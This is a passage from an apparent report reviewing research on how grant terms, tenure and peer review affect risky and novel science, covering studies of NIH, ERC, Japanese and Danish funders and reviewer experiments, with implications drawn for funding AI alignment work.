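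They measured novelty by the journals that a paper cites together. They scored each pair of journals by dividing the number of times papers cited both by the number expected by chance. If chance predicts 40 joint citations and there are 10, the pair scores 0.25. They then took the score at the tenth percentile of a paper's pairs, near the unusual end, and used its negative natural logarithm as the paper's novelty. A score of 0.25 gives a novelty of about 1.4, and a pair as common as chance predicts gives zero.

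Wang and colleagues found that competitively funded papers were more novel than block-funded ones, the opposite of what they had expected. After adjusting for field, team size and several other factors, the difference was 0.35, or about a sixth of a standard deviation. This means that the unusual pairs in the competitively funded papers were about 30 percent rarer. But the result depended on who the researcher was.

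| Responding author | Novelty of competitively funded papers minus novelty of block-funded papers |
|---|---|
| All | +0.35 |
| Associate and full professors | +0.60 |
| Assistant professors | −0.34 |
| Men | +0.40 |
| Women | −0.55 |
| At the seven leading universities | +0.89 |
| At other universities | +0.25 |

The gap between assistant professors and their seniors is the most convincing of the three. Women made up only 5 percent of the sample, or about 70 people, and the gap between men and women stopped being statistically significant when Wang and colleagues defined competitive funding more narrowly. The gap between universities could easily be due to chance. The tests also show only whether the groups differ from each other, not whether each negative figure in the table differs from zero. So there is good evidence that competition favours novel work by senior researchers more than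 by junior ones, but weaker evidence that it makes junior researchers' work less novel than block funding would.

One explanation is that reviewers will accept an odd idea from someone they know but want more proof from a newcomer. Newcomers may expect this and propose something safe, so reviewers never see the odd idea. Winning the grant could also make junior researchers more cautious, because failing to deliver what they proposed would hurt their next application.

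Wang and colleagues asked whether each project had gone as planned, to separate the effect of the funding from the choice of projects. They reasoned that a grant can't have changed the course of a project that followed its original plan, so any difference in novelty among those projects must come from which ones were funded. Across all researchers, competitive funding was associated with about the same gain in novelty whether or not the plan changed. This suggests that the gain came from reviewers picking more novel projects rather than from the grants making the work more novel. For assistant professors, competitive funding looked worse in both groups of projects, and much worse in those whose plans had changed.

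This test is shaky, as Wang and colleagues admit by saying it relies on "perhaps heroic assumptions". A grant can affect research by keeping a project on its original course. If a junior researcher noticed something strange halfway through but ignored it because the proposal promised something else, they would report that the project went as planned. The test would then count the grant's effect as selection.

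The sample contains only projects that produced a paper, which is a bigger problem for a study of risk. If block funding lets people attempt more unconventional projects and most of those fail, the failures are missing from the sample and block-funded work looks more conventional than it was. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain why competitive funding did better overall. They argue that it couldn't easily explain why the result reverses for junior researchers, because novel projects would have to fail more often under competitive funding for juniors but more often under block funding for seniors.

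The Japanese allowance was also small, unlike the long, generous support that HHMI gives. The full professor had great authority within the group, so some of the novelty in an assistant professor's paper may have come from the full professor. The study is still relevant to alignment, a young field in which many people with unusual ideas have no track record to reassure a panel. They might produce more novel work with a modest sum they can spend without writing a proposal than with a larger grant they have to win.

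### Before and after tenure

HHMI appointments and block funding change how researchers get money for their work, while tenure affects whether they can lose their jobs. An American university typically hires a new professor on probation and decides after several years whether to offer a permanent post or let the person go. In *Tenure and Research Trajectories*, Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2024) followed 12,611 professors in 15 disciplines who got tenure between 2012 and 2015, and compared their papers from the five years before tenure with those from the five years after.

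Output rose steeply during probation and usually peaked the year before tenure. This happened whether professors got tenure six or fourteen years after their doctorate, so the timing of the peak depends on the contract rather than the person's age. After tenure, output stayed high in biology, chemistry and other laboratory sciences, where most professors published more per year than they had before. It fell in business, economics, mathematics, sociology and political science. Hardly anyone in any field stopped publishing altogether.

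Laboratory scientists work in larger teams than mathematicians and mostly depend more on grants. A tenured biologist still has to win the next grant, and the students and postdocs in the lab still need papers to get jobs, so tenure removes only part of the pressure. A mathematician with a permanent salary can often keep working with little else. In alignment, people who run experiments on large models are roughly in the biologist's position, while theorists are closer to the mathematician's.

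Tripodi and colleagues also looked for changes of direction. They sorted each professor's papers into topics by grouping those that cited the same sources. About two-thirds of professors took up at least one new topic in the five years after tenure, and about a third dropped one. Almost nobody abandoned all their earlier topics. These figures would mean more with a baseline, since many scientists would pick up a new topic in any five-year period.

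Because a topic that is new to a professor may already be familiar to others, Tripodi and colleagues also measured novelty for science as a whole, again using unusual combinations of cited journals. Comparing papers by the same person, they found that the share of novel papers rose after tenure by 1.6 percentage points when they adjusted for differences between subfields, and by 0.7 points when they adjusted for differences between journals instead. Kellogg Insight's *Is Tenure a Golden Age for Research?* (2025), an article from the business school where several of the researchers work, overstates these small increases by describing tenured professors as much more likely to do work that is new to science.

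To check whether tenure was responsible for these patterns, Tripodi and colleagues compared the professors with people on other contracts:

- graduates in the same subject and year who didn't get tenure during the period
- graduates of American doctoral programmes who moved to Britain, Germany or France
- graduates who went to work for American government agencies, such as the national laboratories
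- staff at two large American universities whose posts could not lead to tenure

None of these groups showed the professors' sharp change in output, which is good evidence that the tenure contract affects how much people publish. It is much weaker evidence about novelty, because these comparisons concern output. Novelty also rose without an obvious break at tenure. If a permanent job had suddenly freed professors to pursue more unconventional ideas, a break should appear, though perhaps a few years late because new work takes time to reach print. A slow rise could equally come from experience, more collaborators or a larger lab. Tripodi and colleagues state that their results on novelty are correlations.

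### More novelty and fewer hits

Professors' papers became more novel after tenure, but a smaller share of them were hits, which Tripodi and colleagues define as papers in the top 5 percent by citations for their year and subfield. The number of hits per year generally fell too. Professors also tended to publish their most-cited paper before tenure. Among scientists outside the tenure system, the most-cited paper was equally likely to come at any point in their sequence of papers.

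The hopeful interpretation is that researchers produce fewer hits after tenure because they explore more. People who take more risks will fail more often, and a university that wants an occasional breakthrough should accept that. Part of the drop may also be due to timing, since Franzoni and colleagues reported that highly novel papers tend to collect their citations late, and papers from after tenure had had less time to do so.

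The less hopeful explanation is that tenured professors have weaker incentives. Someone who can't lose their job has less reason to spend another six months turning a decent paper into an excellent one. They may also have less time to do it, since senior professors do more teaching, mentoring and administration. The fall in output outside the laboratory sciences fits this explanation better than the hopeful one, though risky projects that are never published would also reduce output.

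Some evidence helps to choose between these explanations. Tripodi and colleagues compared hit rates by topic for about 5,000 professors who started a new topic after tenure. Papers written before tenure on topics that the professor later kept had the highest hit rate. After tenure, papers on those same topics had a much lower hit rate, below even that of papers on new topics. If exploration were the main reason for the decline, the new topics should have had the lowest hit rate. Much of the decline therefore came from professors continuing to work on their old topics.

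That seems to count against the hopeful interpretation, but it doesn't prove that professors were slacking. Tripodi and colleagues suggest that the old topics were running out of good questions, which would be a sensible reason to start new ones. Novelty also rose a little within the old topics, so some of the continued work was exploratory too. The comparison also makes the new topics look better than they were, because it leaves out attempts that produced nothing publishable.

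Hits could also have fallen without any change in behaviour. A group of equally able researchers might each have a 50 percent chance of a hit during probation and the same chance in the next five years. If the university gives tenure only to those who had a hit during probation, all of the tenured professors will have had one before tenure, but only about half will have one after. The university selected people who had just been lucky, and their luck returned to normal. Real tenure decisions depend on more than hits, but they do depend on recent success. Comparing tenured professors with scientists outside the tenure system can't rule this out, because nobody selected those scientists for success in those particular years.

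Funders can be fairly confident that people with secure jobs mostly keep working, at least if they have already passed a demanding selection process. It is much less certain that security makes them bolder. Tripodi told Kellogg Insight that organisations that want innovation should provide some security. This is reasonable advice, but it rests more on the theory than on a one-point rise in novelty.

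### Staying too long with an old approach

Long-term support might also do harm by letting people continue work that the rest of the field has overtaken. Bao, Lu and Li (2026), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, studied a case in which old expertise lost value quickly. In December 2012, a neural network called AlexNet did far better than earlier systems at recognising objects in images. Over the next decade, deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, displaced much of the statistical work that had dominated machine learning.

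Bao and colleagues identified 5,359 researchers who had published at ICML or NeurIPS, the field's two main conferences, in the ten years before 2013. They followed these researchers' papers at the same conferences until 2022. To measure persistence, they used a language model to score, from 0 to 100, how closely each year's papers resembled the author's earlier ones. They measured impact by ranking each paper's citations against those of other papers from the same conference and year.

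After the shift, researchers who changed their work less published more but had less influence. Each ten-point increase in similarity to their old work was associated with 0.28 more papers a year and a citation rank 1.8 percentile points lower. The loss of influence was close to zero until 2015 and grew to about 2.8 points by 2022. Their topics going out of fashion explained only about a fifth of this loss. Persistent researchers also got fewer citations than others working on the same topic in the same year.

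Researchers who had been publishing the most moved the least, as did members of large, long-standing teams. They had the most to lose from retraining, because researchers usually publish less while learning a new method.

The effect is modest, and one check failed to confirm it. Bao and colleagues paired 926 persistent researchers with 926 similar ones who had moved further from their old work. The persistent researchers published 0.84 more papers a year, but their citation rank was only about one point lower, a difference that could be due to chance. The study also leaves out work published outside these conferences, and many of the original researchers soon stopped appearing at them.

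Bao and colleagues have no data on grants or contracts, so they can't show that long support keeps people in outdated work. The way funders judge researchers could explain their results at least as well. Staying put produced more papers, so a researcher whose next grant depends on paper count has good reason to stay put, even on a one-year grant. A longer grant could make moving easier by covering the year or two when a researcher is learning the new method and publishing little. The other career studies offer some support for this, since HHMI investigators changed their keywords more than the control group and most tenured professors added a topic. But neither study looked at a field undergoing such a sudden change.

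Persistence also helped produce deep learning. Researchers had discussed deep networks for decades, while most of the field thought them computationally impractical and theoretically inelegant. Bao and colleagues found that people whose earlier papers were already close to deep learning published more after 2013 than otherwise similar researchers, because they had less need to change direction. A funder who pressed everyone to follow the field's main direction in 2005 would have pushed people away from deep learning.

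A funder can't tell in advance whether a researcher should persist with an agenda, but it can avoid forcing the choice. A five-year grant to a person lets the holder stay with an unpopular agenda or leave one that has failed, while one tied to a project with fixed deliverables makes leaving harder every year. This is a particular danger in alignment, where a new kind of AI model could undermine an agenda's main assumption before the grant is half over.

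### How much a career comparison can measure

Career studies can cover a decade or more, which few funding experiments can. They also record what scientists did with real jobs and real money, whereas a survey has to ask what they would do with a longer grant. But career studies are poorly suited to detecting the rare, very large successes that are the reason for funding high-variance work.

Suppose 2 percent of excellent scientists make a discovery that transforms their field, and HHMI's terms double this to 4 percent, an enormous benefit. Among 73 investigators, that would mean about three such discoveries instead of one or two. But even if the terms had no effect, there would be about an 18 percent chance of three or more. A study this small could not reliably detect the benefit, so economists count highly cited papers instead. These are common enough to compare, but many only report solid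 work on a popular subject. Citations would be a worse measure in alignment, because a neglected agenda has few other researchers to cite it.

Career studies also leave out people who never joined research or who left early. The tenure study begins with people who got tenure, and HHMI chose from scientists who had already succeeded in the ordinary system. Neither can show how many people with unusual ideas left earlier because they couldn't afford to wait for a permanent job. In alignment, where a good researcher may have a well-paid alternative in ordinary AI work, those missing people could matter more than any change in the behaviour of people who stayed.

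A funder may welcome selection, which economists treat as a nuisance because they want to know what a contract does to a given person. If five-year grants attract bold people who would otherwise have left the field, the funder gets bolder research even if the grants don't change anybody's behaviour. But the field gains nothing if the grants only draw bold people away from another alignment funder. To tell which happened, someone would have to record where applicants came from and what the unsuccessful ones did next.

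The effect of the grant terms themselves is easier to isolate. A funder could choose its grantees in the usual way and then draw lots to decide which get three years and which get six, with the same yearly budget and reviewers. Prestige and selection would be the same for both groups. The funder would still have to wait several years for the results, and it would need either many grantees or a measure of success that occurs more often than breakthroughs.

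## What grant records show about risk, renewal and changes of topic

How a funder handles renewals determines whether researchers can count on it to tolerate early failure. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, studied more than three decades of NIH grant renewals.

They looked at R01 grants, the standard NIH award for scientists who run their own labs, and followed 103,164 terms of these grants between 1980 and 2015. NIH renewed 45 percent of them. Azoulay and Greenblatt had no access to the proposals or the reviewers' scores, so they judged how risky each grant was from the papers that credited it. They used four measures:

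- **Extreme outcomes:** the gap between the citation ranks of the grant's most-cited and least-cited papers. A grant with one paper at the 98th percentile and another at the 12th scores 86.
- **Disruption:** how far later papers cite the grant's work while ignoring the older work it built on. Each grant gets the score of its most disruptive paper.
- **Pivoting:** the share of keyword pairs in the grant's papers that the scientist had not used in the previous five years.
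- **Standing out:** the share of keyword pairs that appear in no other funded proposal from the same panel, NIH institute and year.

They then compared the grants with the highest and lowest scores on each measure, adjusting for the scientist's age, citations and earlier funding, as well as the university's funding, the panel and the year.

| Measure | Renewal of the safest tenth, compared with the middle | Renewal of the riskiest tenth, compared with the middle | Gap between the two | Gap as a share of the middle's renewal rate |
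|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | +5.1 points | −4.4 points | 9.5 points | 20.5% |
| Disruption | +8.9 points | −2.2 points | 11.1 points | 24.4% |
| Pivoting | +4.1 points | −2.8 points | 6.9 points | 15.2% |
| Standing out | +2.7 points | −1.3 points | 4.0 points | 9.5% |

When risk is measured by extreme outcomes, NIH renewed about 51 percent of the safest grants, 46 percent of those in the middle and 42 percent of the riskiest. The gap was similar in later renewals of the same grant and stayed fairly stable over the 35 years.

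On every measure, very safe work gained more than very risky work lost. For disruption, the advantage of the safest grants accounts for four-fifths of the gap, and the most disruptive grants did better than those just below them. So an ordinary NIH scientist had little to lose by taking somewhat more risk, but could gain something by taking less.

NIH could reasonably keep its standard grants conservative if it funded risky research elsewhere. Its separate programmes for high-risk research, which Azoulay and Greenblatt left out of their data, made up only 1.4 percent of comparable awards in 2021.

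### Whether the penalty is too large

Reviewers may have good reason to be wary of risky grants. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Franzoni and Veugelers, 2025) reports a finding by Hill and colleagues that the impact of scientists' work falls steeply the further they move from their earlier work. A panel that marks down a change of topic may be predicting that lower impact.

Azoulay and Greenblatt argue that the penalty is still excessive, partly because of where it falls. Funders learn most from a risky project when they know little about the scientist or the subject, so they should be most tolerant of risk in those cases. At NIH, the penalty was larger for new investigators on most measures, and smaller for members of the National Academy of Sciences. Highly novel research also faced a larger penalty for pivoting and standing out, but the penalty did not clearly differ on the other two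 measures. In a revised abstract, they write only that the penalty "tends to be sharper" for novel research.

The result for new investigators has another possible explanation. One poor paper will hardly change a panel's opinion of someone it has followed for twenty years, but it may be a third of the evidence about a newcomer. Even a panel that didn't dislike risk would then react more strongly to a newcomer's results.

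Their other argument is based on patents. Among the grants that NIH renewed, those with riskier first terms later produced papers that inventors cited more often in patents. This held on all four measures, though the result for extreme outcomes reversed after adjusting for first-term productivity. The reasoning comes from the economist Gary Becker's work on discrimination. If an employer demands more from one group of applicants, the people it hires from that group should perform better than its other hires.

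This reasoning can mislead when one group varies more than the other, and risky grants almost certainly vary more. Suppose NIH renewed every grant with an expected value above 50. If safe grants were spread evenly between 40 and 60, and risky ones between 0 and 100, the renewed safe grants would average 55 and the renewed risky grants 75. The risky grants would look better even though NIH had applied the same cutoff to both groups. A fairer test would compare grants that only just won renewal, but Azoulay and Greenblatt would have needed the panels' scores for that, so the patent evidence is at most suggestive.

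### Risk inferred from results

In the revised abstract, Azoulay and Greenblatt define risk-taking as a choice a scientist makes beforehand, but their measures come from what the scientist later published. A cautious project can produce one hit and one dud by luck, and a badly run one can produce a dud for reasons unrelated to risk. Adjusting for the number and quality of a grant's papers shrinks some of the gaps but does not remove them.

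Pivoting and standing out are closer to choices, because they describe what scientists worked on rather than how well it went. They also show the smallest gaps, 15.2 and 9.5 percent. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the larger gaps partly reflect disappointing results rather than a dislike of bold topics.

The study covers only scientists who had already won a grant. Azoulay and Greenblatt think this makes their estimates too low, since panels may have rejected the riskiest proposals and some scientists may never have submitted their risky ideas. They also had to leave out grants that produced no papers, which probably include the clearest failures.

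The data also do not distinguish scientists whom NIH turned down from those who never applied for renewal. Most probably did apply, because NIH approved 34.5 percent of renewal applications in 2015 and 35.9 percent of the grants in that year's sample were renewed. If many scientists had not applied, the share of grants renewed would be lower. But scientists who changed topic had a particular reason to seek a new grant instead of renewing the old one, which could explain some of the pivoting gap.

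Azoulay and Greenblatt describe their results as correlations. Something they couldn't measure, such as how well a scientist runs a lab, might affect both the papers and the renewal. By their calculations, unmeasured factors would have to matter more than all the measured ones to account for the entire result. The penalty is therefore probably real, but it may be smaller than the table suggests.

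### Who wins grants in Europe

The best evidence on how funders treat new applicants comes from the European Research Council (ERC), which the European Union set up in 2007 to support high-risk, high-gain research. In *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research*, Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2025) found that applicants whose previous papers cited new combinations of journals were less likely than others to win a grant, even among people with excellent publication records. The penalty was greater for early-career applicants, although Franzoni and Veugelers note that it did not affect those at top institutions.

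*Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, used novelty as a proxy for risk. The published version claims only to measure novelty, which is a safer claim. The earlier version also discloses that Veugelers sat on the ERC's Scientific Council from 2013 to 2018, so the criticism comes partly from an insider.

Veugelers and colleagues also asked whether winning a grant made scientists bolder. They found no effect among senior scientists. Early-career winners later published more highly novel work than those who lost, but partly because the losers cut back. Suppose 10 percent of each group's papers were highly novel before the competition. If the winners stayed at 10 percent and the losers fell to 7, the grant would appear to raise novelty by three percentage points even though the winners' work had not become more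 novel.

Veugelers and colleagues cautiously suggest that rejected applicants had learned that novelty isn't rewarded. If so, a competition could make a field more conventional even if the winners do excellent work, because most applicants are rejected. A funder might reduce this effect by telling rejected applicants when their unusual idea was not the reason for the rejection.

Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin (2021) studied Sinergia, a Swiss programme for collaborative, interdisciplinary and breakthrough research. Franzoni and Veugelers report that scientists inclined to novel work were more likely to apply but less likely to win. Ke, Pan and Mao (2025), in *The geography of novel and atypical research*, add that these scientists got lower ratings. In a French scheme for new research areas, scientists with a history of novel work were more likely to apply but no more likely to win. So inviting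 bold proposals seems to attract scientists who do novel work, but it won't help them win if the panel judges them in the usual way.

A study of the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a private Danish funder, suggests that novel proposals lose out at the panel meeting rather than in individual review. Reviewers there score proposals alone before a panel meets to choose. Feliciani and colleagues found that novel and conventional proposals got similar individual scores, but after the meetings novel proposals were 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to be funded than conventional ones with the same score and budget in the same call. The overall success rate was 21.4 percent, so this was a relative drop of roughly 7 to 9 percent. The effect is small, but it suggests that a funder could gain something by changing how panels reach decisions, even with the same reviewers.

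### Why novelty helped at NIH

Azoulay and Greenblatt measured novelty separately from risk and found that NIH renewed novel grants more often than conventional ones. This advantage was about as large as the penalty for risk. The European results appear to show the opposite, but the panels in those studies were judging something different, and the researchers defined novelty differently.

An NIH panel considering a renewal can see that the novel work has already produced papers, but an ERC panel has to decide whether to trust someone with a new project, and the applicant's earlier novel papers may not have had time to collect many citations. Franzoni and Veugelers note that an average panel member reviews more than 100 proposals in each round of the ERC's grants for younger scientists. With that workload, panel members may rely on citation counts, which would hurt applicants with novel work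 most when they are young.

Azoulay and Greenblatt counted pairs of keywords that had first appeared together in any medical paper within the previous three years. Such pairs can be fashionable, since many labs may take up a new technique as soon as somebody shows that it works. The European studies of applicants mostly used unusual combinations of journals. These often result from crossing disciplines, and most ERC panels cover a single discipline. The choice of measure matters even within NIH. Packalen and Bhattacharya, whose work Franzoni and Veugelers summarize, found that NIH favoured ideas seven to ten years old over both newer and older ones.

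These explanations are plausible but untested. Researchers could test them by applying both novelty measures to the same applications, at the first award and at renewal.

Novel work can be fairly safe, as with the Human Genome Project, so NIH could also reward novelty while penalizing risk. Azoulay and Greenblatt give the example of Barry Marshall and Robin Warren's 1984 proposal that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers. Most doctors doubted the idea, but it was easy to test.

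An alignment funder that asks reviewers to reward novelty may get quick studies of the latest AI model rather than risky projects. A mathematical agenda that has struggled for ten years would score badly on novelty, even if it were the kind of neglected work the funder hoped to support.

### What it costs to move a scientist

A funder can also ask for work that nobody is proposing. NIH does this through requests for applications, which set aside money for a stated topic. Thomas Insel, as director of the National Institute of Mental Health, said his institute used them partly to open up neglected fields and to support risky science that might do badly in ordinary review.

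Myers (2020) used these calls in *The Elasticity of Science* to estimate how much money it takes to get scientists to change topic. An algorithm scored how similar the text of each call was to each scientist's earlier papers, giving more weight to rare shared topics. Scientists were more likely to apply if the call was close to their past work or offered more money. Myers compared the two effects to estimate how much extra money would make up for a given distance from a scientist's past work.

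Large calls also attract more competitors, which deters some applicants, so estimates that ignore competition understate the effect of money. When Myers accounted for expected competition in the online appendix, the estimated effect of money rose by about 70 percent. Even then, a one-standard-deviation change in similarity affected the chance of applying about four times as much as a one-standard-deviation change in money.

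Myers concludes that getting a scientist to change topic by one standard deviation takes a fourfold increase in expected grant funding. An abstract of the 2018 working paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put this at an extra $1 million a year. The change of topic is small. A scientist who had just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys might next test a dengue vaccine in monkeys, and a DNA vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV would be one standard deviation further away. *The Economics of Science*, a set of lecture slides by Myers (2023), gives the elasticity as about 0.1, so 10 percent more money changes similarity by roughly 1 percent.

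In the same research area and year, NIH's first-year awards under targeted calls were only about 9 percent larger than ordinary ones, though applicants also had a better chance of winning. The calls still drew proposals further from the applicants' past work than ordinary competitions did, and the changes of direction lasted. Targeted grants raised their winners' publication output at least as much as ordinary grants did. Myers suggests that the scientists who pursue targeted grants may be productive enough to more than cover the extra cost. Targeted calls can therefore be good value, even though paying a typical scientist to make a large change of topic is not.

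### Filling a neglected agenda

Who applies to work on a neglected agenda depends a lot on who already works on related topics. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), a summary of Myers's research, reports that being among the 1 percent of scientists closest to a call's topic had about 100 times as much effect on applying as being at the 80th percentile. A funder that wants mathematical guarantees for AI systems would probably do better to approach people who already prove theorems about machine learning than to offer very large grants to everyone in AI. It could also write the call in terms familiar to those people, to show them how much of their existing work carries over.

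A small field makes this harder. In Myers's data, about one in 1,800 possible pairings of a scientist and a call led to an application. At that rate, the roughly 140,000 potential applicants to NIH would submit about 77 applications per call, and a field of 2,000 people would submit about one. An alignment funder with an unusual agenda will often have to recruit from outside alignment.

Changing topics may be cheaper in alignment than in biomedicine, where a single piece of lab equipment often costs more than $100,000. Someone who works with proofs or code has less to replace, but would still lose specialist knowledge and have to build a new reputation. Students who haven't yet specialized have less of either to lose. Myers measured distance from scientists' earlier papers, so the fourfold figure is weak evidence of what it would take to attract these students.

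A funder that persuades scientists to change topic should also avoid penalizing them for it later. Azoulay and Greenblatt compared NIH scientists whose original proposals already described a change of direction with those whose proposals did not. The penalty for pivoting was about the same in both groups, so a panel's approval of the change did not seem to protect scientists at renewal. A funder that recruits people to a neglected agenda should therefore decide in advance how it will judge them, and compare their first results with those of other newcomers rather than people who never changed topic.

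## Experiments with reviewers and with scientists

Grant records can't show whether NIH panels dislike risk or merely react to disappointing results. Experimenters can get closer to an answer by randomly assigning reviewers to proposals, or by adding a flaw to a proposal and leaving the rest unchanged. Economists have also asked scientists what they would do with hypothetical grants whose terms were set at random, but the lack of real money limits what the answers can prove.

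### How experts judge new ideas

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran their experiment inside a real competition. An American medical school offered seed money for research on endocrine (hormone-related) diseases and received 150 short proposals. Boudreau and colleagues recruited 142 of the school's researchers as evaluators, including some who worked on these diseases and others who had no connection with them. Each evaluator scored 15 randomly chosen proposals for likely impact, from 1 to 10, without knowing who had written them. The scores mattered because the top 12 entries won $2,500 each and formed the basis for a second round worth $1 million.

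About 14 people read each proposal, so Boudreau and colleagues could compare how specialists and outsiders judged the same text. They measured an evaluator's distance from a proposal by comparing the proposal's subject keywords with those of the evaluator's own papers. The closest evaluators scored proposals about one point lower than the most distant evaluators did.

Specialists don't seem to have marked down close work to protect themselves from competitors. If they had, they should have been hardest on proposals that were both close to their own work and highly novel, and they weren't. Scores also rose steadily with a proposal's distance from the evaluator's own work, and nearly all the evaluators followed this pattern. Boudreau and colleagues think that specialists notice more than outsiders, and that the extra things they notice are mostly flaws, because outsiders can see a proposal's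 merits more easily than its flaws. This is plausible, but nobody knows how good the proposals were, so the specialists may have been too harsh or the outsiders too kind.

Scores can be distorted when different people review different proposals. If specialists review a popular alignment agenda and generalists review a neglected one, the neglected agenda may score higher even if it is no better. A funder could correct for this by estimating how far each reviewer's expertise is from each topic, as Boudreau and colleagues suggest.

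They found a penalty for highly novel proposals, which puts neglected agendas at a disadvantage. They measured a proposal's novelty by the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. The most novel proposals scored an estimated 2.7 points lower than the least novel ones, after adjusting for the author's record, the topic and the format. The most novel fifth of proposals accounted for most of this penalty. Among fairly conventional proposals, a little more novelty raised the score.

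The evidence for this penalty is weaker than the evidence about specialists. An experimenter can randomly assign reviewers to proposals but can't make a proposal more novel without changing it in other ways. Boudreau and colleagues had the author information they needed for only 689 of the 2,130 scores. At 14 scores per proposal, that is about 50 proposals, so the most novel fifth may have included only about ten. They also concede that very novel ideas may be worse on average. Their result conflicts with the Danish grant records that Feliciani and colleagues studied, in which individual reviewers gave novel and conventional proposals similar scores.

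If the penalty for unfamiliar ideas is a mistake, adding reviewers won't remove it. After Boudreau and colleagues accounted for differences between proposals and between evaluators, individual scores still varied by about 1.7 points. Averaging 14 independent scores reduces that noise to about 0.45 points (1.7 ÷ √14). But if all 14 reviewers mark down an unfamiliar idea by a point, their average is a point too low. The evaluators in this study never saw the applicants' names, so hiding names doesn't remove the penalty either.

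### How reviewers react to a known risk

Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, tested reactions to risk more directly. They asked 605 experienced reviewers to score two mock critiques of 300 to 400 words, like the summary a panel member hears from a colleague who has read the whole proposal. One critique described a proposal with no weaknesses. The other, chosen at random from three versions, described a moderate risk in the scientific approach, in the lead scientist, or in both. One risk was that side effects discovered in the first stage could make the later stages impossible. All the critiques praised the work's novelty in the same terms.

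When a proposal's only risk was an inexperienced lead scientist, 65 percent of reviewers scored it worse than the flawless one. The figure was 79 percent for a risky approach and 88 percent for both risks together. Reviewers also disagreed more about the riskier proposals. When a proposal had a risk, a reviewer's opinion of its significance and novelty had less influence on the overall score. Gallo and Schmaling conclude that penalties for risk outweigh rewards for innovation.

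Sensible reviewers could have produced much of this pattern. The risky proposals offered no larger payoff, so they deserved lower scores. The weaker influence of significance also follows from the expected-value rule that Franzoni and Stephan recommend. Adding 10 to a project's value adds 9 to its expected value if its chance of success is 90 percent, but only 5 if the chance is 50 percent. To show that reviewers are too cautious, an experiment would have to include a riskier proposal with a payoff large enough to make up for the risk.

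Some of the reactions are harder to defend. Reviewers gave the lead scientist lower marks when only the approach was risky, and they marked down the research environment although its description hadn't changed. Their doubts about the approach seem to have lowered their opinion of everything else.

The critiques also described the risks in specific terms but the benefits only as "high potential for translational impact". Gallo and Schmaling suggest that this may have led reviewers to give the risks too much weight. Many real proposals probably have the same imbalance. Ke and colleagues relate the bias against novel work to reviewers' fixation on feasibility and possible pitfalls. In alignment, it is much easier to point to the step in a mathematical agenda that is likely to fail than to describe what the finished theory would allow developers to do. A funder could ask applicants to describe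 specifically what their work would make possible if it succeeded.

There is little reason to expect that recruiting reviewers who call themselves adventurous would fix a cautious panel. Gallo and Schmaling gave their reviewers a personality test of openness to experience, which psychologists sometimes use as a sign of risk tolerance, but the results didn't predict the overall scores they gave. The test may have been a poor measure of how people treat scientific risk.

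### Whether scientists want agencies to average scores

An agency also has to combine its reviewers' scores. NIH relies mainly on the panel mean, which doesn't reflect how much reviewers disagree. In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) asked scientists whether they would also rely mainly on the mean.

Carson and colleagues recruited 313 biomedical researchers who had all won NIH grants. In each of four rounds, participants ranked four proposals as if deciding which to fund. The titles and abstracts came from real grants, but the experimenters made up the review scores and varied their average and variance independently. Participants who cared only about the average should have ignored the variance.

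They didn't ignore it. When two proposals had the same average, participants tended to prefer the one that reviewers disagreed about more. They would accept an average 0.1 points lower in return for a variance one point higher. That is roughly the same as ranking proposals by the average plus one-tenth of the variance. Carson and colleagues' own examples show how this changes the order, on a scale where 9 is the best score:

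| Average score | Variance | Average + 0.1 × variance | Percentile under NIH's rule | Percentile under the scientists' preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 | 3.3 | 6.63 | about 50th | 44th |
| 6.5 | 2.3 | 6.73 | 63rd | 55th |
| 6.3 | 9.5 | 7.25 | about 50th | 63rd |

The preference for variance was small. Raising a proposal's average score by one standard deviation increased its chance of being chosen by 18 percentage points, while raising the variance by one standard deviation added only 1.8. Carson and colleagues applied these preferences to four sets of review scores and found that about 5 percent of funding decisions would change, or about 10 percent when they used the preferences of participants who were closer to a proposal's topic.

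Those specialists liked disagreement more than outsiders did, whereas Boudreau and colleagues found specialists to be harsh. Their different tasks may explain the contrast. Boudreau's specialists looked for problems in a proposal, while Carson's interpreted other people's scores. Someone who knows a field well can find many flaws in an idea and still recognize that experts are divided over an open question. Outsiders may not be able to tell this kind of disagreement from noise. The difference between specialists and outsiders appeared only among participants who said they always read the abstracts, so it probably came from understanding the topic.

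Reformers often complain that one hostile reviewer can sink a proposal. Carson and colleagues cite a study by Jerrim and de Vries in which a single negative review cut the chance of funding from about 55 percent to 25 percent. Yet Carson's participants gave high and low scores roughly equal weight. Arithmetic may explain why a bad score does so much damage. If four reviewers give a proposal 8 out of 9, a 9 from a fifth reviewer raises the average only to 8.2, while a 1 lowers it to 6.6. When an agency funds only the top few proposals, one averaging 6.6 will be rejected, even if nobody on the panel gives bad scores more weight than good ones.

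Money also affects how much disagreement people will accept. In a second experiment, Carson and colleagues asked 250 other scientists to choose four proposals out of ten, then told them they could fund only three. The scientists tended to drop a proposal with a higher variance than the ones they kept. But when the budget grew to five, they didn't favour high-variance proposals for the extra place. A funder whose budget is cut may therefore lose its most contested projects and not replace them when the money returns.

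None of this shows that contested proposals lead to better research. Carson and colleagues couldn't test this because NIH has refused to give researchers access to individual reviewers' scores. It also isn't clear which proposals divide reviewers. Gallo and Schmaling's reviewers disagreed more when a proposal was riskier, but Boudreau and colleagues found no more disagreement about novel proposals than about conventional ones. A funder that rewarded disagreement might therefore find more risky work without finding more novel work. It would also fund some proposals that one reviewer had misread. Golden tickets, which are one way to act on disagreement, have the same problem.

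### Imaginary grants on random terms

A better panel can only choose from what scientists propose. Many funders hope to get bolder proposals by offering longer grants. When HHMI extended its appointments from five years to seven, it said that stable support lets scientists take more risk. In their slides for *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Tham and Myers (2023) quote a similar claim from the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds medical research.

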